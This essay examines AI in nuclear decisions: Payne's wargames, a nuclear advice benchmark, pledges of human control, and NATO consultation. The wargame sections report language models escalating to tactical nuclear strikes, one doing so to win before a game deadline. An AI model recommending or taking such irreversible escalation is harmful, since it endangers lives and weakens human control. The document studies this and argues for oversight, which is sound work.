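The British MPs were reacting to an imaginary AI system, but researchers have also let real ones make nuclear decisions in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, play national leaders in games with and without a deadline. One model escalated far more when it had a deadline, and another hardly changed.

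### Twenty-one games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

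Each turn had three stages:

1. Reflection: the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next move.
3. Decision: it announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. These are some of the steps:

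| Level | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | complete surrender |
| 0 | all forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | all-out conventional war |
| 125 | announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | a nuclear test or remote explosion as a demonstration |
| 450 | a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | a threat to destroy major cities |
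| 950 | a final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The numbers rank the options but do not measure harm. Only 50 points separate a final warning from the destruction of cities, while 200 separate a demonstration from a tactical strike.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A big enough lead ended the game at once.

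### What the deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns. If neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached | 175 | 900 |
| Claude: median of the highest level reached | about 850 | about 850 |
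| GPT-5.2: average level of all actions | 78 | 200 |
| Claude: average level of all actions | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Gemini's average hardly changed either, from 183 to 180. GPT-5.2 had escalated unusually little in the open-ended games, but the deadline raised its average to about Claude's. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and several times they predicted a milder move just before it escalated sharply. A staff that tested a model only in exercises without time pressure could also underestimate how far it would escalate under a deadline.

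In one game, the players competed for mineral deposits that would go entirely to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and won by launching a tactical nuclear strike. Its written reasoning included the phrase "no future turn to recover". The strike was sensible under the rules because the game then ended and the opponent could not retaliate. A real government would have to deal with the aftermath, including possible retaliation.

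The deadline limited the number of turns, but the models still went through the same three stages on each one. Payne's results therefore show what they did when a loss was about to become final, not how they would decide in a hurry. Ministers considering a request for selective release could face both problems, since NATO's front might be collapsing while they had only an hour to read the request.

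Payne's games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games concerned an alliance's credibility or a shift in power between the two states. The games with deadlines included a feared nuclear first strike, in which the instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and a plot to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 might have escalated in those games without any deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but thinks each model's behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to point to the deadline.

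The mineral scenario gives Payne some support. National survival was not at stake there, yet GPT-5.2 reached escalation levels of 450 in one game and 725 in the other. Its highest level in any open-ended game was 450. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds are the right comparison, but they are not among the 21 games. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2 played five open-ended games, one of them against itself, and eight with a deadline.

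### Accidents that only escalate

Payne added random accidents to represent technical failures, misunderstandings and unauthorized actions. When a model chose an action at level 125 or above, the program could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. At 10 percent, a player that took ten such actions would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

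Accidents had a large effect on the most extreme results. Three games reached level 1,000, but only Gemini chose that level. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Payne reports this clearly, although elsewhere he writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes that wording and the inclusion of accidents in the reported totals.

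The accidents also affect the median of 900. GPT-5.2 played two games in each deadline scenario, and Payne gives its lowest and highest peaks for each, which provides all eight values. Replacing the two accidental 1,000s with the levels GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the median to roughly 790, still far above 175. This assumes that GPT-5.2 had not gone higher earlier in those games.

Accidents in real crises can also prevent escalation. An order may fail to arrive, or an officer may doubt it, as Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983. Payne's game had no such officer. None of the models told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although their instructions prompted them to consider doing so.

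### What the 95 percent means

Payne gives the figure of 95 percent of games for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games with nuclear signalling by both sides, which includes alerts and threats, and he adds that actual nuclear use was less common. In a later passage, 95 percent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, repeats this second claim, and many news reports also said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as calling nuclear use "near-universal".

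The later figure counts every game that reached level 450 or above. This range includes the threats at levels 850 and 950, which a model could make without having fired anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a player threatened a strategic strike without the full effects of nuclear war, apparently because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The figures therefore show mutual signalling in 20 of the 21 games, but they do not show exactly how many games involved the use of a nuclear weapon, which could be close to 20.

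According to the LessWrong post's reading of one of Payne's charts, no model chose level 450 or above in more than 11 percent of its moves, so the 95 percent figure does not mean that the models chose such actions 95 percent of the time. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level, about 96 percent of games would include at least one such move. With a 5 percent chance, about 80 percent would. A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could still recommend one at some point in a long crisis.

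Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support the claim in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than people did in the same scenario.

### Models as advisers

Payne's models acted as leaders, but a government would more likely use a model as an adviser. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, describes how AI might recommend options to a president, for example by pointing out targets that other weapons had already destroyed.

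*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this role. In it, researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend what a state should do. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave each version of a scenario to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend that the state not escalate, or that it threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

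Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, the models recommended a threat or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

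The study did not test deadlines, but it added pressure in some versions of its question by stating that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear recommendations by about four percentage points, a much smaller change than in Payne's games. The two results do not contradict each other, because a single multiple-choice question has no opponent, no final turn and no reward for escalating.

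A commander's staff would have more immediate reason to worry about inconsistency. The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five and staffs from all 32 allies each asked it once, at least one would almost certainly receive that recommendation. An officer who already favoured nuclear use could also keep asking until the model recommended it, whereas staffs at Fallex 68 had to write a convincing request themselves.

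*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* examines whether prompting a model in another language can make it more restrained. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied staffs working in their own languages might therefore get different advice from the same software, though the result does not show how Polish or Turkish would compare with English.

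The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that study could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. The wargame had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether experts would have recommended fewer nuclear threats than the models.

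### Allies who cannot speak

Neither study included nuclear consultation. One of Payne's scenarios concerned an alliance, but the allies existed only in the instructions. Three of them were watching the leader and would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. This gave the leader a reason to look strong, but the allies could not suggest a ceasefire or ask for another day. In a real crisis, some allies would urge firmness and others restraint.

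The models might have responded well to such advice or ignored it. Without it, they never chose any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal, one of which was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the positions held before the crisis. A council that asked for every reasonable option would want to know why the concessions and withdrawals were missing. Jensen and colleagues' list of answers also left out consulting allies and asking for more information.

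Newer models may behave differently, in either direction. The Claude version that Payne used dated from May 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models. The software in NATO's headquarters also has its own instructions and data, so NATO would have to test the complete system rather than rely on results for a similar model.

### An experiment with groups that must agree

A direct test would use people who have to reach consensus. Each group would have six members, five playing allies with different interests and some private information. One ally might be under attack, another host nuclear bombs and a third be far from the front. In the scenario, SACEUR has asked for selective release, and the five must agree whether to support the request, oppose it or ask for more time. Any one of them can block an agreement. The sixth member plays the leader of the nuclear power, who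 hears their views and decides.

This is stricter than real nuclear consultation, which does not require a common view. But it would let researchers measure separately whether allies agree and whether their discussion influences the nuclear power.

The researchers would assign each group at random to one of four conditions:

| | No model advice | Model advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to decide | A | B |
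| 3 hours to decide | C | D |

All four groups would face the same scenario and stakes, which would avoid the main weakness in Payne's comparison. The deadline would also run in real time. Every group would receive the same 40 pages of reports, and groups B and D would also get a model's one-page summary and recommendation. The full reports would mention an unused reserve brigade that could hold the front for two more days, but the summary would leave it out.

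The researchers could then compare how many groups found the brigade. Writing A to D for the percentage in each condition, they would calculate:

**effect of the short deadline on the value of advice = (B − A) − (D − C)**

As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 percent of groups found the brigade in condition A, 30 percent in B, 70 percent in C and 80 percent in D. Advice would have raised the share that found it by 10 points when groups had three hours and lowered it by 10 points when they had 30 minutes, a difference of 20 points. That pattern would fit automation bias under time pressure. If B were well above A instead, the summary would have given hurried groups time to find what it left out.

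Researchers should also record how quickly groups agreed, who opened the original reports, whether the most reluctant ally got to speak and whether anyone asked for more time. Advice might make agreement faster and more common while fewer groups notice the brigade, and researchers who counted only agreements would mistake that for a success.

Researchers would need about 640 groups, or nearly 3,900 participants, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20-point difference in the example at the usual level of statistical significance. There are not enough former ambassadors and defence ministers for that, so members of the public could take part in the large experiment, and a smaller number of officials could work through several crises each. Some of the summaries the officials received would have to be complete, or the officials would soon learn to distrust them all.

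A further version could give each ally a summary from a different model. If the summaries conflicted, the group might go back to the original reports, where it could find the brigade. With only 30 minutes, though, it might spend the time arguing about which summary to believe.

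## Pledges of human control, and what they would require of an alliance

Language models have so far made nuclear decisions only in games, and several nuclear powers have promised that people will keep control of real nuclear decisions. Governments wrote these promises with single states in mind. A NATO nuclear strike could involve a commander from one country, a pilot from another and a bomb from a third, so the allies would also have to agree on whose control they meant.

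### What governments have promised

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. France repeated the promise on behalf of all three at the UN in October 2025, in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the decision itself, since warnings and assessments also inform a decision.

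The United States made a later, narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that lists existing promises and urges other states to make their own. Both American promises are political commitments, not treaties, and neither gives other states a way to check that it is being kept.

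The resolution itself, number 80/23 of 1 December 2025, is broader. The Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* urged all states to support it, but pointed out that it does not necessarily keep AI out of these systems.

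### Why the nuclear powers did not vote for it

Mexico proposed the resolution. 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

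NATO's three nuclear members thus opposed a demand for something they say they already do. They explained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, but they named none. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarize other states' reasons. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves, and China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan found the text too narrow because it left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and disclose information about them.

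That autumn, the United States also warned against "a global governance regime" for AI. This objection concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

The three countries voted against the resolution but repeated their own promise in the same speech. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even a non-binding text that might create expectations about their conduct. A government can also decide for itself what its own promise means.

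None of NATO's other 29 members voted against the resolution, but *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) notes that some states under nuclear protection did not support it.

In their speech, the three countries also objected to another resolution, which had described extended deterrence (the protection of allies with nuclear weapons) as "hastening nuclear decision-making". They said this "does not reflect reality". NATO's history is more mixed, since West German officials in the 1960s favoured quick decisions.

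### Shenzhen, November 2026

The resolution mentions promises by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia. Russia had a chance to add one in November 2026, when the American, Chinese and Russian leaders were due to meet around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that sources told the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the three governments were working towards an agreement on controlling AI in the nuclear field. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* adds that one source thought they could reach consensus on the role of AI in nuclear command.

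Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin did not announce such an agreement. In a four-point declaration issued on 19 November, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI or set a timetable for the dialogue. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

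Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met separately. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

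The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi was proposing cooperation, and the quoted words do not mention the military. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. These reports cite no joint text.

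If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, because it also applies to conventional operations. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who presses a key after a computer has chosen the target would still count as involved. A minister's choice of words in an interview doesn't support much more interpretation than that.

Other NATO members did not take part in these meetings. A future agreement on AI in nuclear command could revive the complaint that some allies made about the 1973 American–Soviet agreement, especially if the new agreement affected systems that NATO used for planning.

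Wider forums have not produced a binding rule either. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Later that year, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

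### What the promises leave out

The promises cover different parts of the chain that runs from a sensor to a nuclear order:

| Promise | Warning and assessment | Consulting allies | Decision to use | Minimum time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | yes, where "critical" | no | yes | none |
| US and China, 2024 | no | no | yes | none |
| UN resolution, 2025 | yes, within nuclear command systems | no | yes | none |
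| US and China, 2026, as Bessent described it | unclear | no | yes, as a "major" military action | none |

The 2022 promise could also cover software that ranks a president's options, since a ranking informs the decision. But the three governments have not said which actions count as "critical" or how much "involvement" is enough. Even an engineer who set the ranking criteria a year before a crisis would be involved in some sense. The UN resolution covers only nuclear command systems, so it would not obviously apply to conventional software such as Maven, even if a nuclear request included a summary from Maven.

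The UN General Assembly expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows" in the preamble to its resolution, but made no demand about them. A state could therefore keep all of these pledges and still give its leader only two minutes to decide.

### Authority without control

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that people can lose control of a decision that they still formally make. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had used the term "meaningful human control" to distinguish real control from a person merely going through the motions. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to software that only advises. Their argument, with the nuclear case foremost, runs roughly as follows:

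1. Tests can show how often a model is right on average. They cannot show whether it is right about the warning now on the screen.
2. Models sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers have exposed such mistakes by looking for inputs that fool a model.
3. Often nobody can tell how a model arrived at its output.
4. A mistaken nuclear strike would be catastrophic, so people must check the output. Checking takes time and may use up everything the software saved.
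5. People in a hurry tend to accept what is in front of them and overlook what is missing. They may also expect more blame for wrongly overriding a machine than for wrongly following it.
6. People are there partly to catch the machine's mistakes. Someone without the time or information to do that has authority but lacks meaningful control.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-makers have control only if they can judge whether the software's findings are true, form a considered view of its advice, weigh the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice.

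The fourth premise is the least certain. Leaders gain time only if checking the software's output takes less time than the software saves, and they lose time if it takes more. Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of gaining time an "illusion" in a heading, but their argument supports only the claim that the gain may disappear. Officers also had to check warnings from older computers, so only the checking that AI adds counts against it. Some of this checking can be quick, because an officer can compare a warning with data from a separate sensor without understanding the model.

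### Six minutes and one recommendation

Suppose that a president has six minutes before missiles reach the capital. Software rates the attack as real with 97 percent confidence and shows one recommended response, a strike on the enemy's missile bases. The president would meet the four conditions to very different degrees:

- Judging whether the warning is true: partly. An aide could ask whether satellites and radars had each detected missiles, the check that exposed the false alarm of 1979. Nobody could find out in time why the model settled on 97 percent.
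- Forming a considered view of the advice: hardly at all. The president could accept or refuse the strike but would have nothing to compare it with.
- Weighing the effects: hardly at all. Advisers would need more than six minutes to explain how many people would die, how many missiles the enemy would have left and what would happen to allies.
- Filtering out bad advice: formally yes, though the president would then have no other advice.

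The argument is fairly sound here, but much of the problem has little to do with AI. If a general brought the president the same single recommendation with the same six minutes left, the president would fail the second and third conditions just as badly. A pledge to exclude AI from the decision would not give the president more time or another option.

The software does have two disadvantages compared with the general. The president could ask the general what he was least sure of and judge him partly by how he answered. The general would also know that he might have to answer for his advice, whereas a program faces no consequences. These differences matter less if the officer who presents the output knows the program's weaknesses and can explain them.

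### Could software improve a hurried decision?

The main reply is that people judge badly under pressure even when no software is involved. Commanders exaggerate, aides forget things, and frightened leaders accept the first plausible explanation. A better program could use the same six minutes to show the president three responses, including waiting. It could show that no radar had confirmed the attack next to its 97 percent rating, and estimate how many submarines would survive if the president waited. A president with this information would probably decide better than one who had only a general and a telephone.

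The American, British and French complaint about the UN resolution fits this reply, though their speech gave no examples. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* reports that Mexico had argued during the same UN session that states should avoid a "narrative of the benefits" of military AI, because talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarization. Mexico's argument is a reason to be wary of the people who promote such software, but it does not show that the software would fail to reduce mistakes.

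Amoroso and colleagues accept part of the reply. They disagree with those who expect speed alone to help, and want designers to slow software down where the stakes are high and have it flag moments when users are likely to rely on it too much. But even well-designed software might not help a leader who had already decided what was happening. Amoroso and colleagues cite research that found people sometimes follow a program's advice only when it confirms what they already believe. A president who expected an attack might notice the 97 percent and skip the line about the radars.

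Exercises could show whether leaders notice missing evidence more often with a program than without it, provided that real leaders take part. Past nuclear attacks cannot answer this question, because there have been too few and none involved such software.

### Hurry that an organization creates

Most NATO decisions on nuclear use would probably allow more than six minutes. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation, such as a missile's flight time, from time pressure that an organization creates. Their example of the second kind is Israel's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. The allegation rests on reporting by two magazines, +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed sources.

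One source said that automation had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Staff felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another source, who described a different program that marked individual people, said he spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The program reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, and such a check would miss most of them.

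If these accounts are right, the 20-second limit was not due to an approaching missile. Officers still formally approved each target, but at that pace they had little chance of finding the errors. The example concerns junior staff making many similar decisions, so it is weak evidence of how ministers would treat a single nuclear request.

The part about blame applies more easily to NATO. An ambassador who asked for another day would have to answer for it if the front collapsed that night, while one who went along with a headquarters summary could later say that everyone had relied on it. This would push ambassadors to decide quickly even if nobody ordered them to.

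### Whose control?

A promise about "sovereign decisions" leaves each government responsible for its own decisions. In an alliance, several governments and their officers would contribute to one strike, and a person in Washington could have full control while people in The Hague had almost none.

Suppose that on the ninth day of a war in the Baltic region, software at SHAPE indicates that a Russian missile brigade is preparing a nuclear strike. SACEUR asks for nuclear release to attack the brigade's base first, with a Dutch aircraft carrying an American bomb. But the software has misclassified a delivery of ordinary ammunition as one of nuclear warheads.

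SACEUR has the best chance of catching the mistake early, because his staff can read the reports behind the conclusion. He would be responsible for making sure that someone did, and for telling governments if no one had. He cannot read everything himself, so his control depends on whether his officers feel free to tell him that the evidence is weak.

The Dutch government controls the aircraft and can keep its pilots on the ground, which gives it more practical power than an ally that is just consulted. But if it has seen only SHAPE's summary, it has no better grounds for refusing than for agreeing. Italy would have less power over a strike flown by American crews from Aviano.

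The American president decides on release and is the only person in this chain whose decision the existing promises clearly cover. The president also judges whether there is time to consult the allies. None of the promises mentions that judgement, though it could deprive the allies of their say. A president who trusted the software's estimate that the brigade would fire within the hour might keep full control of the release but skip consultation, in effect because of the software's output.

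Consulted allies do not control the strike, so Portugal or Norway would not be responsible for it in the way the United States would be. They are responsible for what they say and for whether they support the operation in NATO's name. An ally that stayed silent because it assumed the Americans had checked the evidence would have supported the operation without exercising much judgement.

Long before the war, the software's builders decided which pictures to train it on, what confidence level would trigger an alert, and whether its display would show the evidence against a conclusion. The officials who bought and approved the software share responsibility for these choices. A company can be answerable for concealing that its software had never been tested on ammunition trucks, even though it cannot decide whether NATO should use a nuclear weapon.

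With this many people involved, each may assume that someone else has checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups at SHAPE, in The Hague, in Washington and in one other capital each have a 50 percent chance of catching the mistake. If they check independently, all four miss it about 6 percent of the time. If the other three rely on SHAPE's check, the mistake goes unnoticed half the time, even though all four groups have approved the strike.

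The law would not clearly resolve this afterwards. Amoroso and colleagues describe an unsettled debate about whether a state can be excused for using force if it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Lawyers have discussed the problem mostly in connection with cyberattacks. An alliance would complicate the question further, because the Dutch government might argue that it had relied in good faith on a mistake made at SHAPE.

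Human control in NATO would therefore have to mean that the nuclear power controls release, a host controls its own aircraft and territory, and every ally has a fair chance to judge the evidence before giving its view. This requires time and access to information, both of which involve trade-offs, but it does not require an allied veto over the American decision.

### What the remedies would cost

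Shanahan's proposal to disclose when generative AI has contributed to an assessment is the easiest remedy to adopt. A nuclear request could include a line stating which conclusions came from software and whether a person had checked them against the original reports. In the invented case, that line might have prompted the Dutch to recheck the photographs. But intelligence services might object that it revealed how they worked, and a president with six minutes left might not read it. If nearly every staff paper used AI, readers would soon ignore the label, so it would be more useful to mark only the conclusions that nobody had checked.

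**Independent national checks** by several allies, using their own analysts and sensors, would make them less likely to repeat SHAPE's mistake. This is the most direct remedy for shared errors, but it is expensive. Few allies can afford their own satellites, though neighbours could share them. Washington would also have to give more governments the original intelligence, which would increase the risk of leaks. The checks could take hours and end in disagreement. A government that opposed nuclear use from the start might look for reasons to doubt the evidence, and one that favoured it might ignore them.

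**Earlier consultation.** Talks could begin at the first signs of danger, as they could have after General Rogers's early notification. But if one early warning in ten led to a request to use nuclear weapons, ministers would hold nine unnecessary sets of talks for each one that was needed. An adversary who noticed the talks could read them as preparation for a strike, as the KGB was ready to do in 1983.

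**Agreed guidelines.** Allies can settle in advance what they would want to know and how long they would want to discuss it. For a missile attack with six minutes' warning, this is almost the only way for them to influence the decision. Guidelines written with AI in mind might include these rules:

- No request for release rests on a software assessment that a named officer has not checked.
- A government whose aircraft or territory would take part sees the main evidence behind the request.
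- The request states how long allies have to reply and what would happen if the nuclear power waited longer.
- A commander may not treat a program's estimate of the time left as proof that there is no time to consult.

These rules would leave the final decision with the nuclear power, so they would not create the veto that Washington rejected in the 1960s. The old American objection to fixed procedures could still apply, since an officer might be killed before he could sign. NATO would need exceptions, and a president could interpret them too broadly. Negotiating the rules might take years and expose disagreements that the allies have preferred to leave alone. If NATO published the time limits, an enemy could plan around them, but if it kept them secret, voters could not tell whether their government had a real say.

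Amoroso and colleagues would go further and put similar requirements into a treaty or, failing that, into national military manuals. They also want clear responsibilities at every stage from design to use, and training that teaches officers to doubt the software as well as operate it. A treaty could bind Russia as well as NATO, but states would find it very hard to check what software another state used in its nuclear command, and the nuclear powers' votes in 2025 suggest they have little interest in one. Manuals would be easier to adopt. Training would take up officers' time, and it would not reach ministers and presidents, who need it most, if they continued to skip exercises.

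O'Brien's preferred remedy is forces and command posts that could survive an attack. This addresses the six-minute problem more directly than better software does, because a president could refuse the recommended strike and still retaliate later. Conventional reserves and air defences could provide similar extra time at NATO's front.

It is probably the most expensive remedy and would take years to build. A president who waited might also have to let the first missiles land to find out whether the attack was real, and few leaders could be sure beforehand that they would accept that. Allies would still need agreed guidelines reserving some of the extra time for consultation.
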